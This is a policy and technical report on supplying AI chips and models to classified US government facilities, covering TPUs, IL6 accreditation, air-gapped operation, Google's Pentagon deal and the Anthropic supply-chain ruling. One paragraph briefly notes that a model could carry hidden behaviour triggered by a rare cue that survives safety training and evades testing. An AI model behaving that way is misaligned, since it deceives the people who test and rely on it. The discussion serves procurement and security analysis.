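# AI chips in sensitive government facilities: supply, export control and security

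## What AI accelerators are and what a classified facility asks of them

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the matrix arithmetic of AI models far faster than an ordinary processor. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of those in use outside China, chiefly for large commercial data centres. Governments now want the same chips for classified work on military networks and in intelligence buildings and weapons laboratories. These sites restrict who may handle a machine, which networks it may connect to and what may leave the room afterwards.

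A trained model consists of its weights, billions of numbers in large tables. To produce each token (a word or piece of a word), the machine multiplies the numbers that represent the text so far by one table after another. An ordinary processor does this a few steps at a time, while an accelerator carries out thousands of multiplications at once. The limit then becomes memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from memory. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives a bandwidth of 6,528 gigabytes a second for the TPU 8t, Google's training chip of April 2026. If a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes and the chip needs all of them for every token, reading them once takes about 15 milliseconds. A single user who receives one token per pass then gets at most about 65 tokens a second, however fast the chip does the arithmetic.

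### GPUs and custom accelerators

The graphics processing unit (GPU) began as a chip for drawing images. It still consists of thousands of small programmable cores, to which Nvidia and AMD have added circuits for matrix arithmetic. It can run weather models and physics simulations as well as AI, and both firms sell it to cloud companies, server makers, laboratories and ministries. Nvidia held an estimated 90 per cent or more of the AI chip market in June 2026, according to TechSpot's *Google is spending billions to turn its TPU chips into a real*, partly because many AI laboratories already rely on CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system.

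A custom accelerator gives up some of this generality. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) devotes much of its area to large matrix units, and Google designed it for its own buildings. The idea dates from 2013, when the Google engineer Jeff Dean calculated that the company would have to double its number of computers if 100 million users each used speech recognition for a few minutes a day. Google first kept the chips to itself, then rented them out through its cloud. It first delivered TPUs to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, according to an earnings call reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). Google's parent company did not name those customers, and Google still keeps most of its TPUs for its own models and for rental. Amazon also designs its Trainium chips for its own data centres and rents them out through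 Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Individual GPUs from Nvidia and AMD are faster than Google's TPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* listed Nvidia's Rubin R200 at 50 petaflops and AMD's MI455X at 40 in November 2026, against 12.6 for the TPU 8t and 10.1 for the TPU 8i, Google's chip for running trained models. (A petaflops is a thousand trillion operations a second, here on very short 4-bit numbers.) Google compensates by wiring 9,600 TPU 8t chips into one pod, which works out to about 121,000 petaflops and two million gigabytes of memory. It also competes on cost. When the research firm SemiAnalysis ran one large open model in September 2026, Google's previous TPU, Ironwood, produced 50.4 per cent more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B200. Much of this advantage disappears in a secure room with space and power for only a few racks, where the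 speed of each chip matters more and the owner pays for guards and inspections regardless of what the chips cost.

Custom accelerators depend on their designers' software, though less than they used to. Google's own tools, the JAX framework and the XLA compiler, turn a model into instructions for the TPU. Native TPU support for PyTorch, a framework that originated at Meta and is used by many AI developers, was still in preview in April 2026. By October, Meta was serving models in production through a native PyTorch version for TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google's TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Amazon had just announced an open-source counterpart, TorchNeuron, for Trainium2 and Trainium3. Gaps in software support cause more trouble in a closed facility, where a programmer cannot simply download a missing library.

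The network is harder to replace. TPUs in a pod exchange data over Google's own links, in layouts that Google varies to suit the job. Across 1,024 chips, a message crosses up to 16 links on the older grid layout but at most seven on the TPU 8i. A facility that wants this performance has to adopt Google's whole system and rely on Google's knowledge of how to run it. Gartner analyst Chirag Dekate made a similar point in TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* in April 2026, saying that Nvidia engineers its systems for many kinds of operator to deploy, whereas TPUs are mostly run by Google or outside specialists.

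| | Nvidia and AMD GPUs | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual way to get one | Buy a server from one of many makers, or rent | Rent from Google; direct sales to some customers since 2026 | Rent from AWS |
| Main software | CUDA (Nvidia), ROCm (AMD), PyTorch | JAX, XLA, and PyTorch since 2026 | Neuron, and PyTorch through TorchNeuron |
| Links between chips | The designer's own links inside a system, standard networks beyond it | Google's own links and network | Amazon's own links and network |

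### The parts of a server that someone has to trust

An accelerator shares its server with several other components, and a flaw or an implant in one of them can expose the data the others handle. The closest component is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the accelerator's own package that hold the model weights and the user's text while the model runs. Google's TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of HBM and its TPU 8i has 288, according to the company's April 2026 figures.

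The host processor is a conventional processor that runs the operating system, prepares the data and passes it to the accelerators. Google pairs one of its own Axion processors with every two TPU 8i chips. Whoever controls the host can normally read a prompt before the accelerator receives it. Google's most security-focused system, the TPU 8tx of November 2026, uses an AMD host instead of Axion. The likely reason, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, is that the protected software Google had already audited runs only on x86 processors, such as AMD's.

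Firmware is the low-level code that sits beneath the operating system and starts each component. The host, the accelerator and the network card each have their own, often stored in a flash chip that keeps its contents without power. Manufacturers sign this code cryptographically, and a well-designed component runs only code with a valid signature. This protection depends on the manufacturer keeping its signing key secret, because anyone who stole the key could write firmware that every chip of that type would accept. Some chips also offer attestation, a signed statement of their identity and the software they are running.

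The management controller is a small separate computer on the server's main board. It has its own processor, firmware and usually its own network socket, and it keeps running when the server is off. Administrators use it to restart the server or rewrite its firmware remotely, and an intruder could do the same. Hewlett Packard Enterprise calls its version iLO. Google Cloud's *Update and patch device*, a set of instructions for an appliance that works without any outside connection, has separate steps for the iLO firmware and the BIOS, the code that starts the server.

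On the TPU 8t, network cards can move data directly into and out of the accelerator's memory, bypassing the host. Gupta and Mugazambi rightly say this increases speed, but it also prevents security software on the host from seeing that traffic, so the owner has to trust the network card too.

### From design to delivery

These parts come from different companies. Engineers first design the chip by describing its circuits in code, often with help from outside firms; Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time* names Broadcom and MediaTek as Google's partners on the chips of April 2026. A foundry, usually TSMC of Taiwan for the leading accelerators, then prints the design onto silicon wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. A packaging plant joins the memory stacks and the processor on a common base, a delicate step with few qualified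 suppliers. Server makers mount the packages on boards, add the host, the management controller and the network cards, and load the firmware. The finished racks then go to the customer.

A malicious change to a chip's design would reach every buyer, but the attacker could not know which copies would end up in a classified facility, and thousands of other customers might notice something odd. During assembly and delivery, the racks may already carry a government address, so an attacker would need to alter only those. Even at this stage, the work can be split between companies. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, Google surveys the closed site and draws up the design, and an outside hardware company ships the racks.

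### Classification, IL6 and the SCIF

The White House set the present American classification levels in Executive Order 13526 of 2009. Officials mark information Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Even people with a Top Secret clearance may see some intelligence, called Sensitive Compartmented Information, only if they have been admitted to the particular compartment it belongs to.

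For cloud computing, the Defense Department sorts information into Impact Levels, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified data up to Secret. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out the detailed rules in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). An IL6 service must run on dedicated equipment in a closed enclave, physically separate from any customer outside the federal government, and users reach it through SIPRNet, the department's Secret network. DISA expects the equipment to be an "exact or close copy" of what the company sells commercially. The guide does not cover work above Secret, for which the intelligence agencies offer their own approved clouds.

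Accreditation is the formal approval that lets such a system handle classified data. For a commercial cloud, it has two stages. First, a part of the Defense Department sponsors the service, an independent assessor tests it, and DISA's authorising official grants a provisional authorisation. Then the official responsible for each military system that will use the service must accept the risk to that system's data and issue an authority to operate. A cloud that the government owns and runs on its premises needs only the authority to operate.

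DISA grants the provisional authorisation to a specific service, not to a whole company. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* lists Azure Government Secret as its authorised service. AWS lists its Secret Region, and Google's authorised service is its air-gapped cloud. As of 20 April 2026, Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* listed "GPU-enabled servers" as covered by the authorisation but did not list TPUs.

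The rules behind these approvals may change. On 12 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, under the director of the National Security Agency, and gave it power to issue binding security directives (Hernandez, 2026, *Trump signs new order establishing cyberscruity principles for US national security systems*). DISA already takes many of its IL6 controls from that committee.

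Compartmented intelligence adds requirements for the room itself. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) directive *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010) confines all such material to accredited facilities, known as SCIFs. A SCIF can be a room, a vault or a whole building, and there are probably thousands of them, according to FAS's *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities*. The head of an intelligence agency, or a delegate, accredits each one. Before that, inspectors examine the site and its design and construction records, and a specialist checks the protections against stray electronic signals that an eavesdropper could pick up.

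Under ODNI's *Standards for the Accreditation and Reciprocal Use of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2016), security officials re-evaluate a SCIF at least every five years, and it needs new accreditation after any major modification. A dense rack of AI accelerators draws far more power than office computers and may need liquid cooling, and running new pipes and cables through a SCIF wall could well count as a major modification.

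### Running a machine behind an air gap

An air-gapped system has no connection, wired or wireless, to the internet or to its supplier. IL6 is slightly looser because the service connects to SIPRNet. Google describes its air-gapped racks, which come with GPUs, as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity" (*Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped racks*).

Staff carry software updates in by hand. They download the software on a machine with internet access, copy it to a portable drive, take the drive inside and compute a checksum, a short number derived from the whole file, to confirm that the file has not changed on the way. Google Cloud accepts SHA256 or MD5 checksums. MD5, the older method, is a poor choice against a deliberate attacker because researchers showed in 2004 how to make two different files with the same MD5 value. Even a strong checksum proves little if it travelled on the same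 drive as the file, since anyone able to swap the file could swap the checksum too. Carrying updates by hand also takes time, and a known flaw stays open until someone brings in the fix.

Everyone with access to an IL6 system must be a US citizen. The minimum background check is a Tier 3 investigation, which is the level required for a Secret clearance. Staff whose mistakes could affect the whole government need a Tier 5 investigation, as do at least five of the provider's people, for higher-level meetings with officials. Cleaners need a Tier 3 investigation or an escort. The provider must also hold a facility clearance or show that it can get one, and the clearance process includes its top managers.

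These rules reduce the number of people who can repair a broken machine. An engineer at the supplier's headquarters cannot log in from the ordinary corporate network, and Google Cloud warns that its usual support interface may not work with the air-gapped product. DISA's reference designs allow a provider's staff to administer an IL6 service from another site, but only from inside the Secret enclave and with a SIPRNet security token. Otherwise, someone with a clearance has to work on the machine in person. Many contractors know Nvidia hardware, but far fewer people outside Google have maintained a TPU.

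Failed parts are also harder to deal with in a classified facility. In a commercial data centre, a failed drive goes back to the manufacturer under warranty. At IL6, DISA forbids on-premises providers to reuse or dispose of storage hardware at a lower classification, and they must use the National Security Agency's methods to make the data on any retired device irretrievable. The rule refers to storage hardware, and it is less clear how it applies to accelerators. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but the board may also carry flash chips that keep theirs. A cautious security officer may keep the whole board, so the facility would have to buy spares in advance and write off the boards that fail.

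### Export licences

An AI chip used inside the United States needs no export licence, but sending one to an ally's data centre may require one. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. Its control list puts advanced AI chips in category 3A090 and the computers that contain them in category 4A090. Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends largely on its total processing performance, a measure of computing power. A licence is written permission from BIS to send specific goods to a named recipient for a stated use, often with conditions on security or resale. The controls also cover later transfers between foreign countries, and they can apply to chips that never enter the United States if a foreign factory made them with American technology.

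### Withholding, tampering and reading

Before relying on one of these chips, a government needs to know whether the supplier can withhold the hardware or its updates, whether someone can tamper with the hardware, and whether someone who has the machine can read what runs on it.

A supplier may withhold chips without any dispute with the customer. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the company's first priority was to allocate what it needed for its own frontier models, which leaves outside buyers waiting when chips are short. Because no outside network reaches an air-gapped machine, a supplier cannot switch it off remotely, but it can still withhold repairs and spare parts. Customers who rent are more exposed than those who own, and foreign customers depend on BIS as well as on the seller.

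Tampering can happen at any step from design to delivery, and after delivery through an update or an insider. Buyers can't check every transistor in a finished chip, so they rely on signed firmware, attestation where the chip supports it, and knowing who handled the equipment.

To keep stored data from being read, DISA requires that military customers be able to encrypt it with keys that only the Defense Department controls. This protects the data if a drive is stolen. But a processor normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and anyone with enough control of the machine can then read the weights and prompts. In an American Secret facility, clearances and locked doors keep such people out. An owner whose model runs in someone else's building or in another country has much less control over who can get to the machine, and has to depend more on protection inside the chip.

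## Google's TPUs and the Pentagon's classified networks

Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that runs on racks of equipment at a closed site, without a link to Google's network. American defence and intelligence agencies can use it for classified work. In April 2026, Google and the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) were reportedly discussing whether to add TPUs to it.

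### The authorisations and the 2026 talks

Google won its highest authorisation first. In April 2024 the government cleared Google's cloud platform for classified data, which let the company compete with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle for contracts worth billions of dollars, according to Nextgov's *Google is now authorized to host classified data in the cloud* (2024). Palmer, a vice-president of Google's public-sector division, wrote in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that the authorisation covered Top Secret and Secret work for the intelligence agencies, but only Top Secret work for the Defense Department.

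On 28 May 2025, Google announced that it had received IL6 authorisation, which it needed to handle the military's Secret data. Washington Technology's *Google is ‘all in’ on government business* (2025) reports that the effort had taken nearly three years. The authorisation also covers a portable appliance in a rugged case, designed for tasks such as translation in places with no connection. Google's Gemini models were by then available at both the Secret and Top Secret levels, according to Palmer's *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance* (2025).

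Google was meanwhile expanding its work on the Pentagon's unclassified networks. It won an AI pilot contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. In November it agreed to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes on unclassified systems, according to DIGITIMES. In December Gemini became the first model on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform.

Google and the Pentagon held talks about classified networks in April 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* relayed an account that two people with direct knowledge of the talks gave to The Information, a technology news outlet. They said Google would add racks of GPUs to Google Distributed Cloud in the short term while also working with the Pentagon on TPUs, which nobody had yet run inside an accredited classified environment.

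On 28 April The Information reported that Google had signed an agreement for classified use of its AI. Press accounts cover the models and the conditions on their use, but not whether Google also promised GPU racks or TPUs. Google Cloud's list of IL6 equipment, reviewed eight days before the agreement became public, included GPU servers but no TPUs. No public source up to early December 2026 reports a TPU running in a classified facility, but an intelligence agency could have quietly taken delivery since that review.

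### Why authorisation is not capacity

DISA's authorisation covers a design, made up of specific software, procedures and kinds of server, but it does not supply any machines. According to The Information's source, Google had relatively little hardware inside its accredited boundary, the set of equipment and connections that the assessors had approved. An agency could therefore have had permission to use Gemini on Secret data but only enough computing power for a small pilot.

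Google can't borrow capacity from its commercial data centres, because IL6 equipment must stay separate from the machines that serve ordinary customers, so it has to install enough for the busiest hour. Suppose 2,000 analysts use Gemini during a crisis but only 200 in an average hour. Nine-tenths of the machines in a Secret enclave would sit idle most of the time unless other cleared users had work for them, whereas Google could rent out spare machines in a commercial data centre.

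Google also started with few classified customers. It had about 14 per cent of the overall cloud market in late 2025, against 28 per cent for AWS and 21 per cent for Microsoft. Tom's Hardware describes a wider gap in classified work, where both rivals already run substantial workloads. A company with few customers has little reason to buy racks it can't use elsewhere, and agencies have little reason to move their work to its cloud until those racks are in place. Google had a financial incentive to break this deadlock because its public-sector division was aiming for about $6 billion in bookings from 2025 to 2027, including $2 billion from defence.

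TPUs are an obvious way to add capacity because Google controls their supply and already uses mostly TPUs to train and run Gemini in its commercial cloud. But it is hard to get them working in a building that Google's ordinary systems and staff cannot reach.

### Moving a TPU into a closed site

A GPU server is fairly self-contained. It typically holds eight GPUs, the links between them and a conventional host processor. A site can install one, connect it to power and a standard network, and add more later. Nvidia's larger systems, which put 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, are less convenient, but many companies know how to install and service them.

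The main obstacle for TPUs is the pod network. In recent generations, optical switches join the racks by steering beams of light between fibres. Software can change these connections to give a job the layout it needs or to bypass a failed rack. A closed site could order a small group of TPUs and avoid much of this equipment, but it would lose much of the scale that makes up for each chip's lower speed.

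Google has used liquid cooling for its most powerful TPUs since 2018. Pipes carry coolant to a metal plate on each chip and then to a heat exchanger. A modern data centre may have the necessary plumbing, but a secure room designed for office computers probably doesn't, and adding it could require a new accreditation.

The next problem is the XLA compiler, which prepares each model for a particular number and arrangement of TPUs. If the site receives a new model or must use a different arrangement after a failure, staff must run the compiler again inside the enclave. A new model may need a newer compiler, which may need newer drivers and firmware, and staff must carry all of it across the air gap and test it together. Nvidia's software has similar dependencies, though outside help is easier to find.

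Control software has to assign jobs to chips, monitor the links between them and work around faults. In its own data centres, Google can connect this software to its other internal systems, but a closed site needs a version that runs without any outside systems. Google already has part of what this requires. Its air-gapped cloud runs Kubernetes, a widely used system for distributing jobs across machines, and its commercial Kubernetes service can manage TPUs.

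All of this increases the site's reliance on Google's staff. Palmer described the IL6 platform as "physically located and managed by Google", so the company already needs cleared employees to run it. TPUs would require cleared employees with more specialised skills. They would probably also require a new review by DISA, since a new accelerator comes with new firmware and a new network. Google has not said publicly how many of these problems it has solved.

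The review could be too slow to keep up with new chips. Google introduced four TPU systems in 2026, including the 8tx, which protects data from the machine's operator (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). The original IL6 authorisation took nearly three years. Adding one kind of server should be much quicker than approving an entire cloud, but a classified site may still receive its TPUs a generation late.

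### Google's sales of TPUs, and what a second supplier is worth

Google's recent sales of TPUs for customers' own data centres should make a classified installation easier, because Google had to work out how to install and support the racks in a building run by someone else. But Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said the company had recognised only a small amount of revenue from TPU orders and expected more in 2027, Ghoshal reported. In April, Sundar Pichai had named AI laboratories, financial firms and high-performance computing as possible markets. A weapons laboratory could fit the high-performance computing category, but Alphabet has not said whether any government is among its first buyers.

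A commercial buyer can also keep its TPUs connected to Google for monitoring and software updates, but a classified site cannot. The sales are good evidence that TPUs can leave Google's buildings, but weaker evidence that they can run for years without Google's network.

Google's TPUs appeal to the Pentagon because they offer a supply of accelerators that does not depend on Nvidia at a time when high-end GPUs are scarce. They protect only partly against shortages, since Google and Nvidia both rely on TSMC and Google serves its own needs first.

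The drawback of TPU racks is that they make an agency more dependent on Google. An agency with GPU racks that had a dispute with Google could load another company's model and hire another contractor to maintain the machines. If it had TPU racks, it would still need Google's compiler, control software and spare parts, even if it replaced Gemini with another company's model run through PyTorch.

The plan reportedly under discussion, to use GPU racks in the short term and develop TPU capacity in parallel, therefore looks sensible. GPUs can run many suppliers' models from the start. TPUs make sense where agencies have enough steady Gemini work to keep them busy, preferably under a contract that secures several years of parts and software in advance.

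### The terms of the April agreement

Google's agreement allows the Pentagon to use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works* summarised a report by The Information, which got the details from one person. Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that a Pentagon official separately confirmed the "lawful use" wording, so that part is better supported than the rest.

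The agreement reportedly states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". It also gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Google had been pushing for language prohibiting both uses. The agreed wording looks weaker because "should not" expresses an expectation, and the reported terms do not let Google decide what oversight is appropriate.

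OpenAI describes stricter limits in its own Pentagon contracts. In July 2026 it said they do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The real difference may be smaller, because this is OpenAI's own summary, while the account of Google's terms comes from a leak.

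More than 600 Google employees objected before the agreement became public. In a letter to Pichai on 27 April, they urged him to reject all classified work, because otherwise harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contracts in June. Google defended the agreement as a responsible way to support national security and pointed to uses such as logistics, cybersecurity, translation and fleet maintenance. It also said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human oversight. The employees were right that Google would be able to see little of what happens on a classified network. Whether that justifies refusing the work depends on how much one trusts the government's lawyers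 and commanders.

### Why the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

The Pentagon had asked Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for the same freedom, and Anthropic had refused. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The dispute began in late 2025. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives a detailed history.

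On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

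The Pentagon objected to a company having any say in these decisions. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but that it must be free to use its tools for anything the law allows. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception. He also warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation.

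Thayer (2026) made a more careful version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a vital supplier creates uncertainty for the military if it reserves control over lawful uses. This is a reasonable ground for choosing another supplier, but the government went much further than that.

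On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could not do business with it. He signed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a separate court.

### The two court cases

The case in California depended on a 2010 law about the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Anthropic did not fit this definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for its public criticism. She found it hard to reconcile the claimed fear of sabotage with the government's conduct. Days before the ban, Hegseth had threatened to make Anthropic provide its services under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to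 supply essential goods. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a possible contract: "I think we are very close here."

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has a broader definition, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. A bad motive was unnecessary because the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

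This reading applies well beyond Anthropic, because every company that trains a model, including Google, decides what it will refuse. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asked whether the government could apply the same reasoning to a cloud provider that says it will cut off a customer for not paying. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the ruling would discourage AI companies from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They also argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before assembling the reasons for it. The D.C. Circuit majority disagreed and viewed the designation as a result of the failed contract negotiations, not of Anthropic's public statements.

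Both rulings were in force in early December. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while the California injunction still blocks the wider measures (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but this one may have a better chance because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

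### How long it took to replace Claude

Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude. On 10 September, after the deadline had passed, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that work on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

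In October, the department said it had stopped using all Anthropic products, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported. But several people familiar with the work told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude the week before for intelligence analysis and operations against Iran. They also said Claude had been part of Maven, which is difficult to reconcile with Michael's account unless some uses of Claude continued after the main migration. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* carried the report, in which Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed such models "are not just plug and play".

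Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The same lesson applies to chips. Replacing Claude took more than seven months, even though it mainly involved changing software. An agency replacing Google after installing TPUs might also have to remove racks, pipes and network links.

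### What a supplier controls behind an air gap

Anthropic's dispute also provided unusually clear evidence of what a model company can do after it delivers a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's role on the Pentagon's systems ends when it hands over the model. After that, the company cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude or see the military's prompts. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the scoring cannot change the model's behaviour. In the D.C. case, the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment.

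Google would have more practical leverage than Anthropic had, even though Google's contract gives it no veto, because it would supply the chips, the control software and the operators as well as the model. If Google withdrew its staff or stopped sending parts, the racks would keep running only until a component failed or a security flaw needed fixing. The Pentagon could probably find another contractor for GPUs before the damage became serious, but not so easily for TPUs. Using this leverage would be risky, because the Pentagon would notice immediately, and Hegseth's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act against Anthropic suggests how he might respond.

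Model updates give the supplier a slower kind of influence. To change a deployed Claude model, Anthropic has to train a new one rather than patch it like ordinary software, and the new model replaces the old one only after cloud providers and the Pentagon have tested it. Anthropic still chooses what the new model will refuse and whether to deliver it, and the D.C. Circuit relied heavily on this power. The Pentagon can keep the old model if the new one fails its tests, but its staff would then fall behind as newer models appeared elsewhere.

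Tests should reveal a model that openly refuses military tasks, but they are less likely to reveal one that misbehaves only in response to a rare cue. Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that such hidden behaviour can survive safety training. This partly supports the Pentagon's worry about opaque models, but it applies equally to Gemini and ChatGPT. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other such model. Google's promise to help adjust its filters gives the Pentagon some control over refusals, but filters cannot easily change behaviour a model learned in training.

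Contract terms are the weakest form of control once the system is running. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its two restrictions. A supplier can't act on a breach unless it learns about it, and on a classified network only cleared people can see what users are doing. Google's operators might notice more than Anthropic could, but secrecy rules would limit what they could tell their own management. Even if Google learned of a use it objected to, the reported terms would not let it stop a lawful operation, so it could only complain, sue or refuse to renew. A company that wants firmer limits has to secure them before it signs. Hegseth's January order makes that harder, although OpenAI's description of its contracts suggests that the Pentagon still accepts some limits.

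## Rented and government-owned chips: Amazon's classified regions and Los Alamos

A government can rent AI accelerators for classified work from a company that owns and runs the machines, or it can buy a machine and run it on its own site. American intelligence agencies mostly rent from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, uses a government-owned supercomputer called Venado. OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado in 2025.

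### Amazon's $50 billion plan

AWS entered this business long before Google. It won a $600 million contract with the CIA in 2013 to supply cloud services to the intelligence agencies, opened its first Top Secret region in 2014 and added a Secret region in 2017. (A region is a group of data centres that customers use as a single service.) In November 2025, Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for the American government and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity, with construction starting in 2026. Agencies would have access to Nvidia's chips and Amazon's own Trainium chips. Amazon has not said how it will divide the capacity among its Top Secret regions, its Secret regions and GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified data.

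The intelligence agencies were already short of modern chips. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that a shortage of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips on classified networks hampered the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT. In earlier years the agencies had not budgeted enough for buildings with the electricity and liquid cooling these chips need. By May 2026 the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion, which still needed Congress's consent, and was moving $800 million from elsewhere in the budget to get capacity sooner. Even with immediate funding, the agencies would have faced a long wait, because companies can't quickly convert a commercial data centre to classified use.

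The shortage also made it harder for the government to turn away a supplier whose model ran on the chips it already had. Anthropic's Mythos model could run on the previous generation of chips, so the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, let the NSA keep using it even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The contract the two sides were completing left out the "any lawful use" wording the Pentagon had insisted on, and it kept the model away from Americans' data.

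In June, Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public-sector business, still called the 1.3 gigawatts a "goal", according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). Amazon does not appear to have announced a finished classified data centre under the plan since then, but it might well keep one secret.

### From gigawatts to chips

The electricity supply sets a rough ceiling on the number of accelerators. Nvidia's rack of 72 Grace Blackwell GPUs draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the other equipment in the rack. Cooling and losses add to this, and engineers measure them by power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity a data centre uses to the electricity that reaches its computers. The Army's target for new data centres is 1.15 or less, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Army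 Seeks Power Generation and Data Center Development at Nine Bases* (2026). At 1.15, each GPU needs about 1.9 kilowatts. Storage and network equipment outside the rack add more, so 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per GPU is a reasonable assumption.

At 2 to 2.5 kilowatts per accelerator, Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts would power between 520,000 and 650,000 accelerators. If Amazon spent the full $50 billion on that many, it would have about $77,000 to $96,000 for each, which would have to cover the building and the power supply as well as the chip.

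The real number of Nvidia GPUs will probably be lower. Some of the electricity will go to conventional processors for simulations and ordinary cloud work, and Amazon has committed only to "up to" $50 billion. Nvidia's newer chips also draw more power each. The chip count could be higher if Amazon installed many Trainium2 chips, which draw less power than Nvidia's GPUs but also do less work. It could also be up to 15 per cent higher if Amazon's power figure excludes cooling.

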